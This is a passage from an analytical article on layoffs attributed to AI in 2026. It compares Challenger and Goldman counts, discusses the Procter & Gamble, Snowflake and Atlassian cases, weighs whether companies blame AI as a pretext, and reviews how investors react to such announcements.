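| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |

The 2025 figure follows from the 160% increase that 中财网 reports.

AI's share of announced cuts rose partly because employers announced fewer cuts for other reasons. Total cuts fell by 41%, and more than half of that drop came from government, where cuts had been unusually high in 2025. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share in 2026 would have been 12% instead of 21%. The number of cuts attributed to AI still more than doubled.

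Goldman's own count includes only layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI. It reached 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Challenger's total up to October was roughly 193,000, and the two firms' figures for that month are almost identical. Both firms rely on company announcements, so their agreement does not show that AI caused the cuts.

The monthly AI figures vary so much because a few large announcements dominate them. The 97% drop between May and October does not mean that AI became that much less able to replace people. In November, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble announced that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Announced cuts in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, jumped from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later. If Procter & Gamble's plan accounts for most of Ohio's total, it could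 also account for well over half of the month's AI figure, even though many of those employees will keep their jobs for years.

### Jobs that the counts miss

Layoff counts leave out jobs that companies decide not to refill. The average Wave 2 company with 1,000 employees abolished 120 positions and left 150 unfilled. Challenger or Goldman could record at most the 120 abolished positions, and only if the company announced the cuts and named AI as a reason. They would miss cuts spread over the year without a press release.

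This omission matters because Danish adopters ended up with fewer staff mainly by hiring less. Reduced hiring also affects different people than layoffs do. A graduate who never gets an interview, unlike an experienced accountant who loses a job, does not appear in a layoff count.

Even for abolished positions, the survey and the counts differ widely. American companies in Wave 1 probably abolished about 8% of their positions. If such companies employ just 1% of American workers, or 1.6 million people, they would have abolished about 130,000 positions in a year. That is more than twice the number of AI-related cuts that Challenger recorded for all American employers in the first eleven months of 2025. Either most such cuts are never announced, or executives told Morgan Stanley about many changes that did not lead to layoffs, such as moving a clerk to another department.

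### Whether companies use AI as an excuse

Companies can also blame AI for cuts it did not cause. Oxford Economics argued in early 2026 that some companies were presenting ordinary layoffs as good news, because investors would rather hear about new technology than about weak demand or past over-hiring. It also argued that if AI were replacing many workers, output per worker should be growing faster, which it generally wasn't at the time.

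American productivity growth has since been well above its long-run average, so the test no longer supports the charge as clearly. But the result depends on the industry. The software industry is producing more with fewer people, while output per worker in haulage is falling. Without further evidence, a software company's claim that AI let it cut staff is therefore easier to believe than a haulage company's.

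When Challenger's count of job cuts attributed to AI passed 112,000 for the year, Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that "we are not seeing that in the labor data". Her objection is weakened by the size of the count, which equals about 0.07% of American jobs and would be very hard to see in national data even if AI had caused every one of the cuts. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) also reports advice from Lightcast and Challenger that a company must name the work AI changes in its plan. For example, a bank that has automated the checking of loan documents can say which jobs this affects. Outsiders cannot check a plan that speaks only of "becoming an AI-first organisation".

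Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes business, makes a different criticism in his August article for Fortune. He and his colleagues examined hundreds of AI investment and layoff announcements by listed American companies over five years, as well as the companies' financial results and millions of employee reviews. When companies announced more AI investment, they also announced more job cuts because of AI. But management's optimism about AI had no measurable link to productivity.

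According to Ma, these layoffs are connected to AI, but often because of what companies spend on it rather than because it has taken over the work. After spending heavily on AI, managers want to show investors a quick return, and cutting payroll is the fastest way to do so. Some companies laid people off first to free up money for AI. For example, a company could fund another $50 million of AI spending by dismissing 250 people who cost $200,000 each. It could truthfully name AI as the reason, although AI had done none of their work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, made the same point in April when he said that the money for these jobs was going to AI whether or not it replaced the people in them.

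Ma also argues that such layoffs are self-defeating. Companies whose employees wrote more negatively about AI were less productive, which he attributes to fear, since people who expect to lose their jobs to AI have little reason to help make it work. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation. Struggling companies may have both low productivity and unhappy staff, and their employees may complain about AI because management blames it for cuts that would have happened anyway.

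### What individual companies have done

Procter & Gamble's job cuts are good evidence that AI is not always just an excuse for layoffs. The company's multi-year plan specifies a part of the business, a range for the cuts and a date, so it does not look like a hasty reaction to one bad quarter. Over-hiring at software companies cannot explain the cuts either. But the evidence is limited, because 中财网 describes the means as automation, which in a supply chain could mean robots and conveyor belts as much as the kind of AI that most surveyed companies use.

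Insurance companies announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record, and Allstate is among the insurers planning to reduce staff through AI projects. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger as saying that consumer goods makers and insurers are now tying AI to "long-term plans for how the work gets done". The claim is credible because insurance involves a lot of reading and checking documents, which AI does well. But these are mostly plans, and organisations have so far made fewer AI-related cuts than they expected.

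Layoff counts can mislead on their own. The software company Snowflake cut about 200 positions because of AI but still grew by 37 employees. A layoff count would show a loss of about 200 jobs, while Morgan Stanley's survey could show a gain if Snowflake attributed enough of its hiring to AI.

中财网 lists another software company, Atlassian, with the payments company Block and the social media company Snap among firms that have announced large layoffs because of AI. But Atlassian told ITPro that AI had nothing to do with its recent cuts. The two reports may refer to different rounds of layoffs. If they refer to the same round, a researcher could count those job losses as AI-related or not, depending on whose description they use.

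### How investors respond to job cuts

Companies have more reason to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts if investors reward them for it. Morgan Stanley's Rachel Fletcher found that the European companies making the deepest headcount cuts had outperformed those hiring more actively. Her comparison includes cuts made for any reason, so it cannot show that investors favour AI-related ones. It is also unclear whether the cuts caused the outperformance. A company may cut jobs because new management is reorganising it, and its shares may rise because investors trust that management.

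Ma and his colleagues studied how share prices moved when American companies announced layoffs because of AI. Block's shares jumped, but the average return was close to zero, and in more than half the cases the reaction was negative or negligible. This suggests that managers who expect investors to welcome such layoffs will usually be disappointed.

Companies can still have an incentive to blame AI even if the average share price reaction is zero. Suppose a company has to lay off 500 people because sales are weak. Its shares would fall by 4% if it gave that reason, but would not move if it said that AI had made the jobs unnecessary. Blaming AI would save shareholders 4%, yet a study of AI announcements would show no gain. To measure the incentive, researchers would have to compare such announcements with those of similar companies that made similar cuts but gave other reasons.
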